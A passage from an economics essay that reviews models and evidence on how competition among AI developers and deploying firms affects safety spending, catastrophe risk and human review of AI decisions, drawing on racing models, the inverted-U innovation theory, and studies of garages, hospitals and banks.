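| Any number, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
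| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The danger stops rising at four rivals because by then developers have put all their computing power into capability except the 5 percent for safety. Going from three rivals to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, still about nine times the chance under a common rule.

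With three developers, 7.5 points of the 8.3 percent hurdle come from the contest for the prize. If the prize did not depend on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent. The contest has such a large effect partly because of the hazard externality. Developers ignore two thirds of the danger they create, so they will take large risks for a small advantage. If the contest remained but each developer bore all the danger from its own research, the chance would be 33 percent. Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule to the contest, averaging over the order in which the two forces are removed.

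Making a head start less valuable can reduce risk as much as removing a competitor. If a head start mattered half as much, three developers would run a 49 percent risk, slightly less than two developers would in the original contest. A head start matters less when customers can easily switch to a later, better model. Easy switching also limits what a supplier can demand of a hospital or bank.

### Common rules, restraint and open publication

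In Gan's model, one developer slowing down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a rule binding all three developers. If one slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut the share of their computing power they devote to capability from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring. The developers also wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to go slowly, because each could improve its own odds by breaking it.

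In Gan's model, a small act of restraint by one firm makes its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what they keep anyway, and speed up if it is small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, finding that if one firm commits itself to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. The commitment has to be believable, though, since the firm would be tempted to speed up again once its rivals had slowed.

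A common rule less strict than Gan's best one would still reduce the chance of catastrophe. If the rule could delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, the chance would fall to 47 percent, lower than with two unrestrained developers.

Requiring more safety work reduces the risk less if speed isn't also limited. If all three developers had to use 25 percent of their computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, they would also raise the share they use for capability from 50 percent to 75. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for audits but lets each company set its own speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race.

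Gan finds one other way for any number of developers to move at the pace a common rule would set. If they all published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so none could treat the resulting danger as someone else's. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals. Even a short delay gives a developer a head start and brings back part of the contest.

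This openness differs from the kind that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous. In their model, teams learn how far ahead or behind they are but can't use each other's discoveries. A team that publishes a test score shows rivals how hard they have to race, but it keeps its lead unless it also publishes the method behind the score.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 75 percent risk for three developers is an assumption. Gan took it, along with the 18-month race, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose k so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability. The model shows how the risk would change from that starting point with two developers or a common rule. Gan calls the inputs illustrative.

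Gan also repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Three developers race at 25 percent risk, and a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The racing hurdle is about 7 times the common rule's, instead of 33 times. The contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average, so the hazard externality matters more than before. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of k makes three developers spend exactly half their computing power on capability, because impatience and the hazard externality already lead them to spend more. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at only 5 to 10 percent.

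Another assumption in the main example favours concentration directly. It holds the industry's total danger at a given speed constant however many developers there are, so each new developer reduces the share for which the others are responsible. Gan also tests a version where every developer adds its own fixed amount of danger. The hurdle then peaks at three developers, and with four or five, each goes slightly slower than with three. The total risk still rises with every developer from one to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

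All of these results depend on safety research making progress during the extra time. If nobody learned anything about safety during a delay, a slower race would only expose everyone to dangerous models for longer. A monopolist would then not choose to slow down, and a common rule would not require it. Gan set the rate of learning so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Those figures are also a judgement, taken from the AI Futures Project's example.

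### Rivals who can respond

In the three main models, each developer makes one choice and keeps to it. Real developers can watch their rivals and change course, which can allow two of them to be almost as careful as a single developer with no rivals.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. Only further advances are dangerous, so a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, two competitors never stop at a lower level of technology than a monopolist would, but they may not go much further. In one example, in which better technology lowers production costs, a monopolist stops at a level of 0.511 and two competitors stop at a level no higher than 0.588. Under some assumptions about profits, the competitors stop at the same level as the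 monopolist.

The firms hold back because each can see when the other stops. Once the danger is high enough, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will immediately stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, this no longer holds, and both may race until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm thinks its rival may be too reckless ever to stop.

In a companion model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. They find that two selfish firms may then keep a safe pace without any rule. When the danger is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and the firm in front waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. When the danger is low, both race. At levels in between, either can happen. Keeping a safe pace is harder if firms can hide new capabilities until release,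 because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts.

Competition can make developers release AI systems too early, but it can also make them too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system immediately or test it first and release it later. If the first to release gains many customers, both may release too early. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because the two systems will then probably be either both safe or both unsafe. But if private testing reveals little, each firm may wait for the other to release first so that it can learn what happens when the public uses such a system. Both may then hold back even when they would earn more by releasing together.

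Choi and colleagues also show that a monopolist may release a system at the wrong time. Suppose an unsafe system would cause harm of 100, of which the firm would pay 20, and a safe one would bring the firm a profit of 10 and its customers benefits of 40. The total harm and total benefit are each five times the firm's share, so the monopolist releases the system when society would want it to. If customers gained only 10, the total benefit would be twice the firm's profit, but the harm would still be five times its liability, so the monopolist could release the system too early.

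### From speed and safety to human oversight

None of these models includes a person who checks an AI system's work. Polborn's comes closest, because its players choose how much the AI may do independently. In the others, developers choose how fast to go, how much to spend on safety or when to release. The results apply to human oversight only as far as oversight also slows developers down or costs them money, and makes a catastrophe less likely. Review before release fits this description fairly well, and a race that lasted 69 months instead of 18 would give reviewers almost four times as long. The models don't cover whether reviewers would use that time to read carefully.

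In most of these models, the catastrophe also ruins the developer, so even a selfish monopolist has a reason to prevent it. The monopolist lacks that reason when the harm falls only on outsiders, as in Askell and colleagues' example of a biased pretrial tool.

Most of the results also assume equal competitors, so they are a poor guide to a market with one large firm and several small ones. A developer with 70 percent of sales and three small rivals has different incentives from both a monopolist and one of four equal firms. None of the models includes deployers, such as banks, which would still compete with one another even if a sole developer slowed down.

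## What the inverted-U theory of competition and innovation implies for oversight

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether competition encourages innovation. Their best-known answer, from 2005, is that more competition first speeds up innovation and then slows it down, so a graph of the two looks like an upside-down U. The implication for human oversight depends on whether the innovation removes people or helps them. A bank can innovate by replacing its loan reviewers with software or by giving them a better tool for finding errors.

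### Schumpeter's large firms and Arrow's monopolist

Schumpeter, an early source of the argument from slack, thought large firms were the most powerful engine of economic progress. In a perfectly competitive market, rivals would copy every invention at once, so nobody would pay for the research.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, reached the opposite conclusion by asking how much an invention adds to a firm's existing profits. A monopolist already has profits, and those from the invention partly replace them. Economists call this the replacement effect.

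Suppose customers again buy 100 − P units at a price of P. Each unit costs 80 to make, and an invention would cut this to 40. A monopolist earns 10 × 10 = 100 before the invention and 30 × 30 = 900 after it, so it gains 800. If many firms made the product instead, they would sell it at 80 and earn nothing. An outside inventor could license the invention to all of them for 30 per unit. They would then charge 70 and sell 30 units, and the inventor would collect 900. The inventor gains 100 more than the monopolist, which is the profit the monopolist was already making.

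Dropping oversight in the earlier pricing example is a smaller change, since it lowers unit cost only from 40 to 36. A monopolist's profit would rise by 124. Competing firms would sell 60 units at 40, and the inventor of a way to do without reviewers could charge them up to 4 per unit, or 240 in total. Arrow showed that as the saving shrinks, the ratio of the inventor's gain to the monopolist's approaches the ratio of competitive to monopoly output, which here is 60 to 30. A company selling automatic loan review to a crowded banking industry could therefore earn about twice what a monopoly bank would gain by developing the software itself.

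Arrow used "monopoly" to mean a market that nobody else can enter. He regarded a firm that newcomers could overtake as closer to competition, which better describes the leading AI developers of 2026. He also set aside the problem of copying, and accepted that a monopolist might more easily keep the benefits of an invention. A large company can also run many small research projects at once, so the successes pay for the failures.

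Early British data partly supported both sides. In *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) review work they did with Richard Blundell in the 1990s. Industries that became less concentrated or more open to imports later innovated more, as Arrow's argument suggests. Within an industry, though, firms with larger market shares innovated more.

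### Escaping a rival and catching up with one

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines both ideas in one model. Every industry has two firms that make the same product, and an innovation lowers a firm's costs by one step. Neither firm can get more than one step ahead, because if the leader innovates again, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology. An industry is therefore either level, with two equal firms, or unlevel, with a leader and a laggard.

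In an unlevel industry, the leader earns a profit of p and the laggard earns nothing. In a level industry, profits depend on how hard the two firms compete. If they collude perfectly, they split the leader's profit and earn p/2 each. If they compete fully on price, both earn nothing. The degree of competition, D, runs from 0.5 under perfect collusion to 1 under full price competition, and each firm in a level industry earns (1 − D)p.

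Each firm chooses how much research to do. A level firm that does research at rate x expects x innovations a year and spends x²/2 a year on the research. A laggard does research at rate y and also catches up at rate h by copying the leader for free.

A level firm that gets ahead raises its profit from (1 − D)p to p, a gain of Dp. This gain grows with competition, because level firms then have less profit to lose. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. If firms care about future profits as much as present ones, their best choice satisfies x²/2 + hx = Dp, which gives

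x = −h + √(h² + 2Dp).

Easier copying (a higher h) reduces x because a lead doesn't last as long.

A laggard that catches up raises its profit from zero to only (1 − D)p, which shrinks as competition increases. Aghion and colleagues call this the Schumpeterian effect. The laggard's best choice is

y = −(h + x) + √(h² + x² + 2p).

D does not appear in this formula, but it raises x, and a higher x lowers y.

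### Why the curve turns down

Competition also changes how many industries are level. Either of two level firms can break the tie, so level industries become unlevel at a rate of 2x. Unlevel industries become level at a rate of y + h. In the long run the two flows are equal, so the share of industries that are level is (y + h)/(2x + y + h), and total innovation is

4x(y + h)/(2x + y + h).

With p = 1 and h = 0.5, the formulas give these results:

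| Competition (D) | Level firm's research (x) | Laggard's research (y) | Industries that are level | Total innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 45% | 1.108 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 35% | 1.154 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 29% | 1.146 |

When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead and laggards have good reason to catch up. Many industries are therefore level, and more competition makes their firms do more research. When competition is strong, level firms soon pull apart and laggards are slow to catch up. Most industries are then unlevel, and more competition discourages the laggard, the only firm still doing research. In this example, innovation peaks at D = 0.81.

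The curve is very flat here, since the peak is only 4 percent above the lowest point. Half of the total also consists of laggards catching up, partly by copying, so the best technology advances at only half the rate in the last column. (In the model p is always less than 1, but what matters for the shape is h/√p. With p = 0.25 and h = 0.25, every rate halves and the curve looks the same.)

Innovation follows an inverted U only if h/√p is between about 0.2 and 0.66. Below that range, copying is harder and innovation falls throughout as competition increases. With p = 1 and h = 0.1, it falls from 1.09 at D = 0.5 to 1.00 at D = 1. Above the range, copying is easier and innovation rises throughout. With p = 1 and h = 1, it rises from 1.03 to 1.29 over the same values of D.

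In AI, followers catch up within months, and a rival can copy a decision to dismiss reviewers even faster than it can copy a model. Both facts suggest that h is high and that the curve therefore only rises.

### British patents

Aghion and colleagues tested the theory on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin, after subtracting the cost of capital. This measure ranged from 0.87 (a 13 percent margin) to 0.99 (a 1 percent margin).

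The fitted curve was an upside-down U with its peak near 0.95, about the middle of the sample. Its coefficients imply that an industry would produce more than three times as many weighted patents with a 5 percent margin as with a 13 percent margin, and almost one and a half times as many as with a 1 percent margin. This curve is much steeper than the one in the table.

A successful innovator may drive out its competitors, so innovation can also change the amount of competition. To isolate competition's effect on innovation, Aghion and colleagues used the timing of government decisions that affected some industries before others, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations, the European single market and action by Britain's competition authority. The curve was still an inverted U. The data also fitted the model's predictions that more competitive industries would have wider technology gaps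 between their firms and that the curve would be steeper where firms were closely matched.

Aghion and three other economists published laboratory experiments in 2018 that support the model's account of incentives. When competition was stronger, participants who were level with their rival invested more in research. Those who were behind invested less, especially when the game was short, and fewer pairs stayed level. The experiments isolate cause and effect better than the British data do, but the participants had no shareholders, staff or customers.

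The British data provide little evidence about true monopolies. Even the least competitive industry in the sample had an average margin of only 13 percent, and an industry average can hide a very profitable firm. A profit margin also isn't the same as market concentration. The model always has two firms, whether they collude perfectly or compete until neither makes a profit.

### Tests that disagree

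Analyses of American data conflict on how competition affects innovation. *Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased among listed American manufacturers. The paper's 2011 draft, with data on 7,789 firms, had found that innovation rose. The two versions used different methods to separate cause from effect.

Hashmi's explanation also changed between the two versions. In the draft, Hashmi reconciled the American result with the British one by assuming that American firms were more closely matched than British firms. In the published version, Hashmi assumed the reverse. Hashmi reported some support in the data for each assumption, which suggests that the model can fit almost any result if researchers can choose what to assume about how closely matched the firms are.

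Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, found faster technological progress in more competitive American industries, measured by either patents or productivity. In earlier work cited by Griffith and Van Reenen, Correa found a positive relationship before 1982 and none afterwards. The United States set up a specialised appeals court for patents in 1982, so the change may have come from patent law.

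Studies of imports from China also conflict. *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that these imports reduced American firms' sales, profits, research spending and patents. Hashmi's draft cites a study of half a million firms in twelve European countries that found increases in research, patents and productivity. Laws that promote competition seem to help more consistently. *Competition Laws and Corporate Innovation*, which covers firms in 68 countries from 1991 to 2015, links stricter laws to more patents and more frequently cited patents.

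Individual cases don't settle the matter either. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, one study found that innovation rose substantially after the American government broke up AT&T, the parent company of Bell Labs. Another found that members of illegal American cartels innovated more while the cartels operated than after prosecutors ended them, apparently because they had more money for research.

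In *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, Gelman (2025) reanalyzed the original British data with a different statistical model. He found a probability of more than 99 percent that the curve rises and then falls, but only if he assumed that it has the same shape in all 17 industries. His reanalysis did not address his doubts about using patents to measure innovation and profit margins to measure competition.

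Even if the curve is real, the mix of level and unlevel industries may not cause it. *Reconciling the Original Schumpeterian Model with the Observed Inverted-U Relationship* (2018) offers an explanation based on borrowing. When competition is weak, innovation is so profitable that people without talent imitate talented innovators. Lenders can't tell them apart, so talented innovators struggle to borrow. More competition deters the imitators first, so it initially increases innovation.

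Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that, on average, competition helps innovation more often than it hurts it. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study. The average effect is probably safer to rely on than the exact position of the peak.

### When the innovation replaces reviewers

Suppose a bank can remove its reviewers only after someone develops software that does their work. If the inverted-U theory holds, that software would be developed soonest at moderate levels of competition, and industries with very little or very intense competition would keep their reviewers longer. This would support the case for concentration, but breaking up a moderately competitive industry could also protect reviewers.

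The relief is only a delay, and it may be short. The model describes how fast firms innovate and includes no point at which they stop. If fully replacing reviewers took ten steps in the best technology, the industries in the table would need an average of 18.0 years at D = 0.5, 17.3 years at D = 0.75 and 17.5 years at D = 1. A steeper curve, like the British one, would widen these differences, but firms would still eventually replace the reviewers.

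Relief from the pressure to remove oversight is also doubtful when competition is strong. In the theory, innovation falls there because laggards give up on research when catching up would bring them too little profit. But firms can dismiss reviewers, or give them less time per file, without doing any research. In the pricing example, firms with no profits dropped oversight as soon as one of them did, because they would otherwise have lost every customer. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a Spanish study that adds the threat of bankruptcy to the 2005 model. Laggards that might go bankrupt have a reason to innovate however strong competition is, which can remove the downward part of the curve.

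The case of managers who don't maximise profit supports the same conclusion. Aghion and colleagues discuss a 1983 model by Oliver Hart in which managers care mainly about keeping the firm in business and keeping their jobs. Competition makes such managers cut costs they would otherwise have left alone. They would keep the review department until a competitor threatened the firm, and the pressure to cut it would not ease however strong competition became.

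The removal of reviewers seems more likely to keep rising with competition than to follow an inverted U. In the layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, too, adding firms never reduced automation. In the inverted-U model with h = 1, going from full competition to perfect collusion reduces total innovation by 20 percent. But that reduction comes from two equal firms no longer competing with each other, which a competition authority would try to prevent. AI developers that have similar models and do compete are in the position where the escape-competition effect is strongest.

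Patent data can't directly test how competition affects human oversight, because a company may patent software that checks loans but wouldn't patent its decision to stop having employees read the loan files.

### A leader that rests

In the 2005 model, the most profitable firm does no research. A leader earns a profit of p while its rival earns nothing, and another innovation would not increase that profit because the laggard would automatically move up a step too. The leader has plenty of slack, but it keeps the profit rather than spending it on research.

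A leader like this wouldn't develop software to replace its reviewers or better ways to review. But it would adopt any cheaper method that already existed, since all firms in the model maximise profit. The model therefore doesn't support the idea that a dominant firm spends its slack on oversight. At most, people whose jobs would be eliminated by a future innovation keep them for a while longer.

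The leader stops innovating only until the laggard catches up, which takes 1/(y + h) years on average. In the table's example, this is 1.0 years at D = 0.5 and 1.25 years at D = 1. The pause grows longer as competition strengthens, because stronger competition discourages the laggard from innovating. It is shorter where copying is easy, as it is among AI developers.

The model also assumes that the leader stops innovating, which keeps the mathematics simple. Aghion and colleagues point to an earlier version in which a leader can get any number of steps ahead, and Hashmi changed the model in a similar way. In such a model, a leader can gain by continuing to innovate, because each extra step makes it harder to catch. A dominant AI developer that thought its lead would grow might therefore use its slack to extend that lead.

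### When the innovation improves oversight

The innovation could be a tool that shows a doctor why an AI system recommended a treatment and lets the doctor correct it. If hospitals will pay more for a system with this tool, it can put a developer ahead of its rival, as a lower cost would. The inverted-U theory would then imply that moderate competition is best for oversight. When competition is weak, two developers already making good profits would have little reason to improve the tool. In a fierce market, a developer that had fallen behind would gain too little from catching up. If the tool is easy to copy, however, the strongest competition would be best.

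Developers have this reason to innovate only if the improvement raises their profits. Oversight that protects only outsiders, such as the defendants in Askell and colleagues' pretrial example, may add nothing to p.

The same tool can be used to improve oversight or to reduce it. Suppose software picks out the 200 riskiest of a bank's 1,000 daily loan files. If the bank keeps its 42 reviewers, they can spend more time on the risky files and still read the others. It could instead keep only nine, enough to read those 200 at 20 minutes each, and leave the other 800 with no human review. A bank under little competitive pressure might keep all 42 reviewers, but strong competition makes cutting to nine more likely.

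Mergers raise a similar conflict. Griffith and Van Reenen cite Kai-Uwe Kühn, a former chief economist at the European Commission's competition department, who argues that the most disputed mergers usually involve markets with little competition. On the rising part of the curve, such a merger slows innovation. If two AI developers merged, they might therefore be slower both to automate the work of their customers' reviewers and to build tools that help those reviewers. Which effect is larger would depend on what their customers wanted to buy.

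### Clean cars and what buyers value

*Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues, 2023) found that whether competition encourages clean innovation among car makers depends on whether buyers care about the environment. This is relevant to oversight because a car's pollution falls mostly on people other than its driver, just as the harm from unreviewed AI decisions often falls on people other than the firm's customers.

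Their model resembles the 2005 one, but firms get ahead by making cars that pollute less. Let γ be how many times cleaner an innovation makes a car, δ how much buyers care about pollution, and κ how expensive research is. Buyers will pay γ^δ times as much for a car from the firm that gets ahead as for its rival's, so that firm can charge γ^δ times what the car costs to make. The chance that an industry produces a clean innovation is

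D(1 − 1/γ^δ)/κ.

If an innovation halves pollution (γ = 2) and κ = 0.5, the chances are as follows:

| What buyers would pay for the cleaner car | Perfect collusion (D = 0.5) | Full competition (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra (δ = 0) | 0% | 0% |
| 15% more (δ = 0.2) | 13% | 26% |
| 41% more (δ = 0.5) | 29% | 59% |

Competition doubles the chance of clean innovation if buyers care, and does nothing if they don't.

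Even then, competition can increase total pollution. In the bottom row, it also lowers car prices in industries where nobody has innovated, and those industries sell 41 percent more cars. Total pollution rises by about 3 percent even though clean innovation is twice as likely. The same could happen with AI services. Competition might improve the review of each decision, but if it also made AI cheaper, firms would hand over more decisions, and the total number of errors could rise.

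Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues tested the model with patents from 7,060 firms in the car industry, comparing 1998–2002 with 2008–2012. They counted patents for electric and hydrogen cars as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. They used surveys in 25 countries to measure whether people would pay to protect the environment, and each firm's earlier patents to determine which of these countries mattered most to it.

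Competition by itself had almost no effect on whether innovation was clean. Firms more exposed to environmentally minded buyers shifted towards clean patents, and did so more where competition was stronger. At average competition, a one standard deviation increase in exposure raised the growth of clean patents by 16 percent relative to dirty ones. Where competition was one standard deviation above average, the figure was 20 percent.

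Buyers can tell an electric car from a petrol one much more easily than they can tell real human review from nominal sign-off, so AI firms may compete on appearing to have human review rather than on providing it. Competition would probably help oversight most where customers can check it themselves, such as when a hospital can see how often its doctors override the system and what happens when they do.

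The clean share of the car industry's patents rose by 35 percentage points between the two periods, although people in most of the countries had become less concerned about the environment. Fuel prices, which doubled, account for 20 points of the rise, and environmental policy explains most of the rest. Changes in values and competition together lowered the share by about 1 point. Higher fuel prices made pollution more expensive for drivers whatever they thought about the environment. Damages or fines for harmful errors could likewise make it more expensive for firms to remove human oversight, even if their customers don't care about oversight.

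## Evidence from hospitals, banks, inspections and other industries

Economists have measured how changes in competition affected some of the costly safeguards in hospitals, banks, garages and power stations. More competition weakened safeguards in some cases and strengthened them in others. The reasons for this difference help predict how competition would affect human oversight of AI.

### Garages that pass polluting cars

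In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the fee, so garages can't compete on the price of the test, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the garage then loses their repair work too.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It measured competition by the number of rivals within 0.2 miles of each garage. Each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate, after adjusting for differences in cars and neighbourhoods. About 7 percent of cars failed, so this rise means that garages passed roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. Over the four years, this added up to at least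 39,000 cars. Because a few very dirty cars cause much of all traffic pollution, Bennett and colleagues think the extra emissions could equal those of a million average cars.

The first rival had about three times the average effect on pass rates, which kept rising up to about the sixth rival. A merger that cut the number of garages in a neighbourhood from two to one would therefore improve air quality more than a merger that cut it from six to five.

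Garages might cluster in places where cars are in better condition, which would raise pass rates without any cheating, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. Garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Rivals also did not raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

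The clearest sign comes from a change in the testing rules. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which then take many miles of driving to complete. Cars from the 2000 model year or earlier could take the test with two self-checks incomplete, but newer cars could have only one, which made the trick harder with them. Each rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.254 points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

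These comparisons make cheating the most likely explanation. But garages choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not definitively prove that competition was the cause.

Each rival raised new garages' pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established garages. Almost three quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years, so they had the most reason to fear losing a customer.

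AI companies that hire outside auditors could create the same problem. If a developer can choose who audits its model, an auditor that finds too many faults may lose the developer's business to a more lenient one. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar finding for credit ratings, which bond issuers pay for. After a third rating agency entered the market, ratings rose and became less informative. The comparison is weaker for a bank's own loan reviewers, because borrowers can't choose their reviewer.

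Carmakers also cheated on emissions. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that recognised a laboratory test and changed how the car ran. Research described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* compared laboratory results with more reliable data on actual emissions. It measured competition by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers, and found more cheating where competition was intense. Because few carmakers have admitted to cheating, the research inferred the amount from a mathematical model.

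But less competition did not solve the problem. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The agreement covered the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, which take up space in the car. The companies had relieved one another of competitive pressure and used that relief to provide a weaker safeguard.

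### English hospitals before and after fixed prices

English hospitals have competed under two sets of rules. In the 1990s, public bodies bought care for their local populations and could bargain with hospitals over price. These bodies could see how long patients waited but had little information about the quality of treatment.

In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) measured quality by the share of heart attack patients who died, and competition by the number of hospitals within a 30-minute drive. They also used a change in government policy, which promoted competition until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997. Hospitals with more competition had higher death rates and shorter waiting times. Propper and her co-authors concluded that these hospitals had cut the quality that nobody measured to improve the waiting times that buyers could see.

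The difference in death rates was greatest around 1995, when competition was strongest. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives that better medical technology saved, according to Propper and colleagues' 2003 draft. The study's main weakness is that it relies on one emergency condition, heart attacks. Hospitals may have improved the planned operations they were competing for, so overall quality could have risen even while heart attack care got worse.

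In 2006 the government introduced a different kind of competition. It set a fixed price for almost every treatment and required doctors to offer patients a choice of several hospitals. Patients could also look up waiting times and, from 2007, information about quality.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared hospitals in 2003 and 2007, before and after a reform, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure the concentration of each hospital's market. Heart attack deaths were higher in less concentrated markets before the reform and lower in them afterwards. A 10 percent fall in the index reduced deaths by 2.46 percent, or about a third of a percentage point when the average death rate was 13.2 percent. Hospitals facing more competition did not spend more, and their patients went home slightly sooner. In the version published in 2013, survival was 2.3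 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016).

Heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital. The usual explanation for why competition would still help them is that hospitals compete for planned operations, and the better managers and equipment that result also benefit emergency patients. If so, competition can improve a safeguard buyers cannot see when it depends on the same people and equipment as something they can see.

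Later evidence is less favourable. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, studied the same reform using individual patient records from 2002 to 2010. They compared hospitals by the effective number of equal-sized rivals in their market before the reform. They found no significant average effect on deaths from heart attack or stroke. The death rate after hip fracture fell by 0.62 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.5 percent. This fits the idea that benefits spread within a hospital, because the surgeons who treat broken hips often perform planned hip replacements too, and competition for these planned operations had increased markedly.

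Moscelli and colleagues also cite studies in which competition slightly increased emergency readmissions after planned hip and knee replacements and reduced the improvement patients reported. In 2019, Britain's competition authority published an analysis linking competition to less patient harm, but the Health Foundation's *'Hospital mergers increase death and harm'?* (2019) argued that the analysis could not support that conclusion. The English evidence therefore suggests that competition at fixed prices did little harm and helped some patients, but it does not show a general benefit.

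Fixed prices also have to exceed the cost of treatment if hospitals are to gain from attracting patients. If a hospital receives £5,000 for an operation that costs it £4,000, each extra patient adds £1,000 to its budget, so it has a reason to pay for better care. If the operation costs £5,500, the hospital loses £500 on each extra patient and has a reason to make itself less attractive to them.

AI services resemble the hospitals of the 1990s more than those after 2006, because AI prices are free to fall and have been falling quickly. But these hospitals are public bodies whose doctors care about patients for reasons other than money. A company with fewer people motivated this way might cut hidden quality further.

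### Banks with less to lose

In the United States, deposit insurance repays depositors if their bank fails, so they have little reason to watch how it uses their money. The owners keep the profit if a risky loan succeeds, while the insurer bears much of the loss if the bank collapses. The system still worked well for decades, and major problems appeared only in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) proposed that increased competition led to these problems. When regulation limited competition, owners could expect years of good profits from a bank's charter, or licence to operate, and did not want to lose it.

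Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and insured deposits of 95. It can take a gamble with equal chances of gaining 8 and losing 12. If the gamble fails, the bank collapses. The owners lose their 5 of capital and the charter, and the insurer pays the remaining 7. If the charter is worth 10, the owners can expect 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 15 = −3.5, so they refuse the gamble. If competition has reduced the charter's value to 1, they can expect 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, so they accept it.

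In a 1988 draft, Keeley tested whether banks with more market power take fewer risks, using data on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He judged a bank's market power by how far investors valued it above the book value of its assets. Banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought these banks were less likely to fail. The measure of market power is weak, because investors also value a bank highly for having good managers, who may avoid foolish risks whether or not the bank has rivals.

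Keeley's study is some of the best evidence for the view that secure profits make firms careful. It applies most directly to AI accidents that could put the developer out of business. A charter gives a bank's owners no similar reason to avoid wrongly refusing loans, because the bank can survive thousands of such errors.

Boyd and De Nicolo (2005) argued in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that market power can also make banks less safe. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans, and higher interest rates lead borrowers to choose riskier projects. Suppose a business borrows 100 and can choose a project that returns 115 for certain, or one that returns 122 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the business 10 and the risky one an average of 8.5. At 10 percent, the safe project leaves 5 and the risky one an average of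 6, so the business chooses the risky project.

Boyd and De Nicolo's argument is a mathematical model, so it gives no measured effect. The model treats competition as the number of banks and assumes that loans tend to fail together. Martinez-Miera and Repullo showed in 2010 that when only some borrowers default, the higher interest the others pay protects the bank. In their model, adding banks usually makes bank failure less likely at first and more likely later, so a moderate number is safest.

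A dominant AI developer could affect its customers in the way Boyd and De Nicolo describe. If it doubled its prices, a bank that used its model would have less money for reviewers. Human oversight might then improve at the developer while getting worse at its customers.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Around 2000, American electricity companies sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent producers. Regulators had set the former owners' prices, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

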